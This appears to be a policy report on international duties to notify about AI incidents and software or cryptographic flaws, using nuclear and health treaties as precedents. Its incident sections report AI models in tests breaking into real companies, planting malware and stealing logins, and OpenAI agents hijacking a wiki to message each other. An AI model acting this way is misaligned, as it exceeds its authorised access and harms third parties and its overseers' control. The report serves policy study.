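The state sends the information it has at the time and adds to it at intervals until the emergency ends. It may mark this information as confidential.

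The list in article 1 does not include nuclear weapons, and article 3 provides only that states "may" notify others of accidents outside the list. Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records complaints about the omission. India called the convention defective because radiation from a weapons accident would be just as harmful to a neighbour. It ratified anyway, relying on assurances from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that they would report all accidents. Italy objected because it wanted states to report every accident, even one with purely domestic effects.

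How nuclear law treats weapons matters for AI because armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI. If the nuclear precedent is a guide, governments will accept a binding duty to warn about civilian systems well before they accept one for military systems. Other states may get at most a voluntary pledge on military systems.

### The International Health Regulations

The *International Health Regulations (2005)* of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, require a state to notify WHO of any event on its territory that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The duty applies whatever the cause, so it would cover an outbreak of a virus designed with the help of AI, but not a test showing that a model could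 help design one.

A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment of an event. National authorities are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, WHO may not hear of an event until three days after the national authorities do, and local doctors may have known for longer. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed writing the 48-hour limit into the article on notification (WHO, 2023), but the amended article does not include it. Political approval also has to fit into this schedule. In Britain, the health ministry must sign off each notification, according to UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

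WHO's *Reporting events* sets out four questions that officials use to decide whether to notify. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable. The table applies the questions to the cluster of pneumonia cases that the health commission in Wuhan, China, announced on 31 December 2019.

| Question | Situation on 31 December 2019 | Answer |
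|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | 27 patients, seven of them seriously ill | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Doctors had not identified the cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | No confirmed spread between people, but Wuhan is a major transport hub | Unclear |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS had disrupted travel in 2003, but no country had yet acted | Unclear |

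The first two answers were enough to create a duty to warn, although nobody yet knew what the disease was or how it spread. China did not confirm spread between people until 20 January, so a rule that required proof of it would have allowed China to stay silent for almost three more weeks.

A government that expects other countries to close their borders has a strong motive to keep quiet, but under the fourth question in the regulations, that expectation counts as a reason to notify.

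Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources other than governments, such as the press or doctors. It must then ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information is available. If the state refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. States must also, as far as practicable, report to WHO within 24 hours evidence of a danger abroad that reaches them through infected travellers or contaminated goods.

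Slides from WHO (2023) show that in an average month, staff scan 60,000 pieces of information, find 1,000 relevant signals and identify 35 new events. WHO recorded 4,861 events between 2007 and 2022 but declared only seven international emergencies. The threshold for telling WHO about an event is thus far lower than the threshold for declaring an international emergency. States accept this partly because WHO generally does not share a notification with other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found that the affected state cannot contain the disease.

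### How states behaved: COVID-19 and Omicron

A doctor in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia cases to the local authorities on 27 December 2019. On 31 December, WHO's office in China found an announcement about the cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, after two days instead of the required one. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but a scientist in Shanghai released the sequence, through a colleague abroad, only on 11 January. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

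China maintains that it informed WHO promptly, and it was quicker than the Soviet Union was after Chernobyl. But WHO first learned of the outbreak from a public website, and the genetic sequence, which other countries needed to develop tests, came late. As its drafters intended, the article on unofficial reports allowed WHO to start asking questions without a formal notification, but it gave WHO no power to compel answers.

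South Africa was much more forthcoming. On 24 November 2021 it reported a new variant of the virus to WHO, within days of its scientists noticing it. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at genetic sequencing.

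The regulations are meant to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but WHO could not stop the bans, just as it could not make China act faster. Together, the two cases give governments little reason to report early, and AI developers and the states that host them would face the same problem.

### Staged reports

Both treaties let a state give a warning before it understands what has happened. It can make a staged report, sending a short first notice quickly and fuller reports as investigators establish the facts. The nuclear convention separates the immediate notice from the details listed in article 5. Under the health regulations, a state notifies first and then sends laboratory results, case numbers and the source of the risk as they become available. If it knows too little to answer the four questions, it should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

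Disclosure in the Hugging Face case happened to follow a similar sequence, with the victim giving notice first and OpenAI explaining later. In a planned sequence, the first notice might include only the time, the systems under attack and a way to block the agent. The model's name could follow within a day or so, and the cause after an investigation. Some AI laws already set short deadlines for a first report.

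Staged reporting has two weaknesses. Recipients may treat the first notice as final, as governments did with Omicron before anyone knew how severe it was. A sender can also meet the first deadline and then stall, because it is hard for outsiders to prove that more information was "then available", in the convention's phrase. Fixed dates for later reports would help with stalling. Overreaction is harder to prevent, although a first notice that clearly separates what the sender knows from what it suspects gives recipients less excuse to overreact.

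### What outsiders can detect

Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident when radioactive particles set off alarms outside Soviet control. Viruses are also hard to conceal, since travellers carry them to countries whose laboratories can identify them. A government that hides a large nuclear release or epidemic must therefore expect others to discover it. This gives it a reason to disclose first, which matters because the nuclear and health treaties have few other means of enforcement.

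Many AI events leave nothing comparable to detect. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, and foreign governments have no instrument that would detect the copying. They also cannot detect private test results or escapes that stay within a company's network.

The contrast is smaller for AI events that reach other organisations' systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by itself, just as Swedish staff noticed the radiation, but it could not trace the agent to its owner. With radiation, wind patterns and the mix of radioactive substances usually point to a source. Detecting a release does not always lead to an admission, however. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant there was responsible. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the convention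 may not have required notification anyway.

A duty to warn would add most for hidden events, but nobody can tell whether a state that reports nothing has had no incidents or is concealing them. An AI agreement would need some substitute for the radiation alarm, such as protected channels for whistleblowers or access for outside testers, because it would otherwise depend on the good faith of the states with the most to hide.

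The analogy is weak in two other respects. First, fallout spreads with the wind, so the state that had the accident can work out which neighbours to notify. A self-copying attack may strike anywhere, so the health model fits better because it has a central body that can inform everyone. Second, details of a software flaw may help attackers use it, whereas a warning about where a radioactive cloud is heading does not help anyone create another.

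### Who is bound now

The Corfu judgment binds only Britain and Albania, but the principles behind it are part of customary international law, which applies to all states. The 2001 articles are binding only where they restate that law.

The OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the nuclear convention, four of them international organisations. The parties include the United States, China, Russia and every other state with an operating nuclear power plant. North Korea signed in 1986 but has not ratified, although it declared it would apply the convention provisionally. Many parties, including China, France and India, have opted out of the article that lets another state take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

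The health regulations have 196 parties, and WHO cannot compel any of them to comply. The latest amendments took effect in September 2025, but eleven states rejected them and remain under earlier versions, according to New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations*.

The position of the United States is uncertain. It left WHO on 22 January 2026, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19, according to the US health department's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* reported a dispute over whether the exit is complete while the country still owes dues. The regulations allow states outside WHO to become parties to them and later withdraw, but they have no clause on what happens to the obligations of a member that leaves the organisation.

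## Incidents: which events other states should be told about

Engineers can measure a radioactive release, so the nuclear treaty has a trigger that everyone recognises. AI has no such obvious trigger, and laws and proposals disagree about whether an incident must have harmed someone, how serious the harm must be, and whether a theft or a near miss counts.

A broad definition of an incident produces many notices. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A duty to tell other states about all of them would have meant about one notice a day. A narrow definition can leave out important events. For example, California's new reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

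### Incidents, hazards, near misses and slow declines

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses.

- **Incident.** The system recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient suffers lasting harm.
- **Near miss.** The system makes the same recommendation, but the nurse notices the mistake.
- **Hazard.** An engineer discovers that the system misreads doses written with a decimal comma. Nobody has entered one yet, but someone could.
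- **Slow decline.** Over a year, the share of wrong recommendations creeps up from 2 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, because the hospital's patients have changed and the system has not.

The OECD uses "AI hazard" for any event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and its public monitor counts near misses as hazards. A warning is more useful if it distinguishes near misses, in which a failure has already happened, from other hazards. The other hazards are partly predictions, so the recipient needs to know how good the evidence is.

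A slow decline is hard to report because it has no specific date. Each wrong dose looks like an ordinary mistake, so a rule about single events never applies. Some psychological harm is similar. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single event had set this off. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring the normal level of harm and reporting when it jumps or stays high for an agreed period. In the hospital example, the trigger might be an error rate above 4 in 1,000 for a full month.

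Setting such a baseline takes a lot of data, most of which only developers have. Until someone sets a common baseline, each developer in effect chooses its own. Other states that use the same system would want to know about a decline, but a routine monthly report would be soon enough.

### How the definitions differ

Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes actual harm, whether because it malfunctioned or because of how people built or used it. The link to the harm can be indirect. The harm does not have to be serious, and the definition creates no duty to report.

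The EU AI Act requires reports only of a "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the qualifying outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice for developers of the most powerful models also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

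California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
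- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last can require a report before anyone has suffered harm. Under the others, a developer that discovers the theft of its weights has nothing to report until the thieves or their customers have hurt someone, and the developer may have no way of knowing when that has happened.

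The table applies the three definitions to four hypothetical events.

| Event | OECD | EU rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty system causes one patient's death | Incident | Serious incident | Only if the death followed from theft of a model or loss of control |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, with no known harm | Hazard | Reportable under the code of practice | Not reportable |
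| A model leaves its test environment, but staff stop it before it does harm | Hazard | Not reportable | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a higher catastrophic risk |
| A model copies and deletes data at a company abroad | Incident | Probably reportable under the code of practice | Not reportable |

Elmgren and Koh's proposal for a US-China channel, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead sorts events by cause and excludes clearly hostile acts by a state. But the cause is often unclear at first, as it was to Hugging Face, which is why Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria.

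*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) defines an incident quite differently. Before releasing a model, the developer would write down why it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakens one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. If a company claims that its model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid, and a customer shows that it can, the company would have to report this even if the grid is unharmed. The definition therefore includes near misses. However, the developer writes the claims, and it is hard to show that an event weakens a vague one. The proposal also covers only models released to the public, so it would not have covered the break-ins during testing.

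States should warn each other about loss of control over an AI system or theft of a model's weights without waiting for proof of harm, while others can still prevent it.

### Eight criteria for escalation

The immediate triggers that Gomez and Machado summarise are one step in a longer procedure. In the full paper, Gomez and colleagues reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order and reaches one of three outcomes: "escalate", which calls for an international response; "alert", which gives other countries information or support; or "discard", which means no international action. Other states hear about the event under the first two.

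1. **Cause.** Was an AI system one of the causes? If the evidence is unclear, the case stays open while assessors look for more.
2. **Scope.** Does the event belong to an excluded field, such as defence? Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, but a government might.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a model that would significantly help people do harm, without anyone confirming that the theft is contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? One "yes" is enough to escalate.
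4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a root cause with a recent one? The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for similar uses and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. Assessors then add up the harm from related events.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into one of ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
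6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in two or more countries? Or is it still spreading across borders, and either needs action abroad to contain it or cannot be undone? If so, escalate. Reversible harm that crosses borders but needs no action abroad leads to an alert.
7. **Permanence.** Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Would the averted harm have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert.

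The first two criteria keep out events that only appear to involve AI and make any exclusion explicit. The third comes before any question about harm, much as the health regulations make a few diseases notifiable regardless of the number of cases.

Early in 2026, thousands of users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The case passes both filters but meets none of the immediate triggers. Each image might fall below the severity threshold by itself, but under the fourth criterion the images count as one event because they share a cause, and their total harm is severe enough to escalate.

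The sixth criterion is too broad as written. If an airline's chatbot misstated the refund rules and cost a few passengers in Belgium and the Netherlands €50 each, the procedure would call for an international response, because AI was a cause, financial loss is one of the ten categories, and harm was confirmed in two countries. Gomez and colleagues worry mostly about rules that miss incidents, but this one would cover many trivial cases. Requiring a minimum level of harm at the sixth step would exclude them.

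### The ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten real incidents, then varied the details to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude to spy on targets in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database with about 1.5 million access keys for an AI agent platform | Alert |
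| Chatbot users in many countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
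| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated articles | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network published false stories for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate |

The procedure worked best for severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI system. It was less reliable where harm built up over many small interactions, because assessors could rarely tell whether a particular user would have been harmed without the chatbot. The exposed database did little damage because the people who found it reported it responsibly. The incident mattered because of what criminals could have done with the keys, and only the near-miss criterion covered that.

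Two of the discarded cases seem inconsistent with the procedure. The military case failed the scope filter even though the procedure excludes no field. Gomez and colleagues themselves rated the case's severity at 5 and said it would have met several of the immediate triggers. Under the published criteria it should have been escalated, although in practice governments would probably handle such a case through defence channels. The ricin case should also have stayed open while assessors looked for evidence of AI involvement.

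Ten cases are a small sample, and the same people wrote and applied the criteria. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. The exercise is more useful for showing where information is missing, since in nearly every case the assessors lacked data that the AI developers held.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Four existing rules oblige companies or other organisations to report some of these events to a public authority.

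| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status | Does the information go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Foreign developers report directly to the EU, which has no duty to tell other states |
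| EU AI Act, article 73 | Providers of AI systems in high-risk uses | Authorities in the EU country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally due in August 2026; in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules | National authorities inform the Commission, but there is no duty to tell states outside the EU |
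| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 | No duty; the office may pass reports to the US federal government |
| India's 2022 cybersecurity directions | Companies, data centres, internet service providers and government bodies | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | 6 hours after noticing | In force since 2022 | No duty |

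India's deadline is by far the shortest, but it applies to cyber incidents. These include attacks on AI systems, but would not normally include a model giving dangerous medical advice. Schwab and colleagues found that countries without frontier developers often rely on older rules like this one. Duties tend to fall on companies that use or sell AI applications, and only 22% of the provisions the researchers examined are in binding law. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

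Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 separately requires developers to report near misses. Under the EU code of practice, a developer may mention them in a report on some other serious incident. Gomez and colleagues calculate that this information might arrive only in a four-weekly update, or in a final report up to 60 days after the developer has resolved that incident.

None of the four rules requires a government to notify any government outside the EU. Information crosses a border under article 55 only because most of the developers are foreign. Countries such as Brazil and Kenya receive nothing unless the EU chooses to share the reports.

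### Break-ins during testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour, and it described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

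In the first incident, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and took login details and several hundred rows of data. In the second, a model put malware into a public code library, where it was available for about an hour and 15 outside systems ran it. The model then used stolen login details to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real.

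Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the affected organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic published its account on 30 July without naming the organisations. The next day, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public, according to the news article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

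The first search had missed a set of runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other activity, and found no other cases as serious as these.

Other developers had similar cases. Meta confirmed one in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's model entered the systems of three companies, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

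The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one of the incidents itself. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In this case the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten of the institute's test runs.

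### What the rules would have required

SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report its incidents. Anthropic described no deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The law's provision on deception would not apply either, since Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The Meta and Google break-ins would fall outside the law for the same reasons, unless someone was hurt or a model deceived its developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI case (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

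Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model probably caused. If the five days are counted from 24 July, Anthropic's deadline would have been 29 July, the day before it published its account. Meta has not signed the code, so it is subject only to the Act's vaguer deadline of "without undue delay".

Another OpenAI case shows how much that phrase leaves open. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company waited days or months. OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour,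 according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS.

India's rule would have applied only if one of the affected systems was in India. Its six-hour deadline starts when an organisation notices the incident, and the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

The result under the eight criteria depends on where the affected organisations were. The developers could still shut their models down, so the immediate triggers probably do not apply. If the organisations were in two or more countries, the sixth criterion requires escalation. If they were all in one country, an alert is still likely, because the same failure occurred at several developers and could have done severe damage. Anthropic has not published the organisations' locations, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies.

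Outside the EU, no rule would have obliged a government to tell another state about an incident. That includes Britain, which discovered one involving an American company's model. SB 53 and the EU Act require companies to report incidents, but neither covers a government that learns of one through its own testing.

A simpler trigger would suit these cases better. A state would notify another when an AI system run by one of its developers has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission. Officials would not need to judge how severe the harm was or what the model intended. The number of notices should be manageable, because Anthropic found only four such incidents in 481 million transcripts. There would be far more if the trigger also covered customers who use AI for hacking, and existing cybersecurity channels can handle those cases better.

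Shorter deadlines alone would have achieved little, because all the fixed deadlines start when somebody discovers the event. Anthropic began notifying the victims three days after it identified the first three incidents, but the earliest had occurred in April, about three months before. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Requiring developers to monitor their tests as they run would have saved months, whereas cutting a deadline from fifteen days to one would have saved two weeks at most.

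### What a first notice should contain

The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, which cover the event, the harm, the people and economic sectors affected, and the AI system's data, model and output. The European Commission (2025) aims to align incident monitoring under the AI Act with this framework wherever possible. A first notice needs only a few of the criteria, together with information that helps the recipient respond.

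The table shows a possible first notice from country A to country B about a hypothetical event similar to Anthropic's second case.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | Country A's AI institute, with the number of a duty officer |
| Time | Began on 3 May at 14:00; the developer discovered it on 4 May at 09:00 |
| Event | A model under test put harmful software into a public code library |
| Known harm | Fifteen systems ran the software, two of them in country B; one company lost login details |
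| AI system | The developer's name, and confirmation that it has stopped the model |
| What to do | The name of the software, how to remove it, and advice to change passwords |
| Still unknown | Whether other systems ran the software, and why the model acted as it did |
| Next report | 6 May, or earlier if the situation changes |

The location of affected systems matters more in a message between states than in a report to a domestic regulator. The receiving state can use the location to judge whether it has to act, and under the eight criteria the location can determine whether the event requires an international response.

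An explanation of the model's behaviour should wait. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, arguing that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it said it should have avoided such strong claims about what they believed. The dates and the list of victims in the July account were still useful to anyone who needed to respond.

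Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in the German wiki case that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. That is reasonable for a full report, but a first notice can only list the steps already taken and give a date for the rest.

Companies and governments may also hesitate to put anything in writing that looks like an admission of fault. The Commission's template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A notice between states could include the same statement, which would let a government warn other states before it had settled who was to blame.

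## Vulnerabilities: flaws in software and cryptography

Unlike an incident, which has already happened, a vulnerability can exist for years without hurting anyone, so there may be no victim to notify and no obvious time to issue a warning. Information about a vulnerability is also as useful to an attacker as to a defender. If a flaw in the login page of a hospital's booking system lets people in without a password, for example, the hospital needs to know so that it can take the page offline, but a criminal who finds out can use the flaw to get in.

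Even releasing a fix reveals information about the flaw, because attackers compare the old version of a program with the repaired one to work out what was wrong. Machines without the fix are then in more danger than before it was released.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers and software companies have settled on a procedure called coordinated disclosure, which is meant to get a fix to defenders before attackers learn of the flaw.

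1. **Report.** The finder, often an independent researcher or another company's security team, privately tells the maker of the product.
2. **Secrecy.** Finder and maker agree to keep the flaw secret until a set date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
3. **Fix.** The maker confirms the flaw, repairs it and tests the repair. If several companies' products share the flaw, they try to release their fixes on the same day.
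4. **Publication.** The maker releases the fix and describes the flaw under a public reference number. The finder often holds back the full details for a few more weeks so that users can install the fix.

The deadline puts pressure on makers that would otherwise leave a flaw unrepaired for years.

Governments can get involved at any step. Intelligence agencies look for flaws and may prefer to use them rather than report them. National cybersecurity agencies help people who find flaws contact the makers of the affected products, and after publication they urge organisations to install the fix. Some governments also require companies to report flaws to them while the flaws are still secret.

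Without such a requirement, a government may be among the last to know. In June 2017, researchers told Intel about serious flaws in its processors, and the flaws stayed secret for seven months. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had warned a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Officials in Washington learned of the flaws from the news in January 2018.

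### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and also protects the US government's own. It found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. According to The Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft.

The NSA then lost control of the tool, EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools in August 2016 and offered a set of Windows tools for sale in January 2017. The NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw EternalBlue exploited after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

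On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, WannaCry began to spread. It used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine, locked the files it found and demanded a ransom. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 National Health Service trusts. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's IT body had warned trusts in March and April to install the fix. Many had not, and some were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

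The NSA got a fix to Windows users worldwide by telling Microsoft about the flaw, without having to notify any government. When a single maker can repair a flaw, that maker is usually the best recipient. Other governments need a separate message only if it would help them do something the maker cannot.

Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" but did not reveal that thieves had a working tool to exploit it. Washington could have privately told other governments to install this fix before all others, without explaining the flaw, but that would have amounted to admitting the theft. If Washington sent such a warning, nobody has made it public. A warning would have helped a little at most, because EternalBlue was public for four weeks before WannaCry and many organisations still did not install the fix.

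The NSA caused the longer delay by waiting five years to tell Microsoft about the flaw. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military and urged governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them.

### What states require

| Rule | Who tells whom | When | What other states receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (charter published in 2017) | Government agencies tell the maker, if officials decide to reveal the flaw | Within seven working days of the decision, if possible | Nothing by right; officials may tell allies in secret |
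| China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products (2021) | Makers tell the industry ministry | Within two days | Nothing by right; finders may not tell foreigners other than the maker before publication |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, article 14 (since 11 September 2026) | Makers tell a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller notice | EU countries where the product is on sale normally receive the report; others have no right to it |
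| UN norm on responsible reporting (2015) | States encourage reporting and share information on remedies | No deadline | Information on available remedies, but only voluntarily |

The American process applies to flaws that the government has found or acquired and that are not yet public. Officials from about ten departments and agencies weigh how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, what intelligence the United States would lose by disclosing the flaw, and how disclosing it or keeping it secret would affect companies and foreign relations. Each year, they review the flaws they have kept secret. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept secret.

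The case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of secretly held flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in public records and put the rate at 15% to 20%. If the yearly rate *r* stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Over five years, that is 25% at RAND's rate and 67% at a rate of 20%. Both studies predate AI models that can search for flaws themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The rate is probably higher now, which weakens the case for secrecy.

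China's rules give its government information that foreign governments lack. Companies must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, often long before there is a fix. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Cary and Del Rosso's report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces how this information can reach bodies linked to China's civilian intelligence service.

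The rules allow Chinese researchers to tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its own product, but doing so can still get them into trouble. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division followed ordinary coordinated disclosure and reported a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in thousands of products, to the American foundation that maintains it. In December the ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with the division for six months because the company had not promptly told the government too. The rules also bar a researcher who discovers that a flaw threatens foreign hospitals from warning those hospitals or their government before publication. The Chinese government could pass on the warning itself, but the rules do not require it to.

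The European duty is narrower, covering only flaws that attackers are already using and severe incidents affecting a product's security. It applies to any maker that sells in the EU, wherever the maker is based. When the law was a draft, more than fifty security specialists warned in an open letter that dozens of government bodies would hold a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies would want to steal or use. The final text lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on for security reasons. A delay reduces the risk of a leak, but it means other EU countries get the information later.

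Only the UN norm concerns what states owe one another. Under this voluntary norm, which the UN group of experts agreed on in 2015, states should encourage responsible reporting and share information on available remedies. It does not mention flaws that have no remedy, or whose remedy will take ten years to install.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A weakness in a widely used method is harder to fix than a flaw in a product, because no single maker can repair it. Each bank, phone company and ministry has to replace the method in its own systems.

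The US government has disclosed little about the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to it. In their announcement of 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call to move quickly to post-quantum methods.

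In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that NIST, which sets US civilian cryptography standards, had published only one short statement, which named no methods. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

The vagueness led many readers to confuse the secret findings with unrelated research that Anthropic had published on 30 November about some of the newer methods. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that specialists saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. Even so, a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

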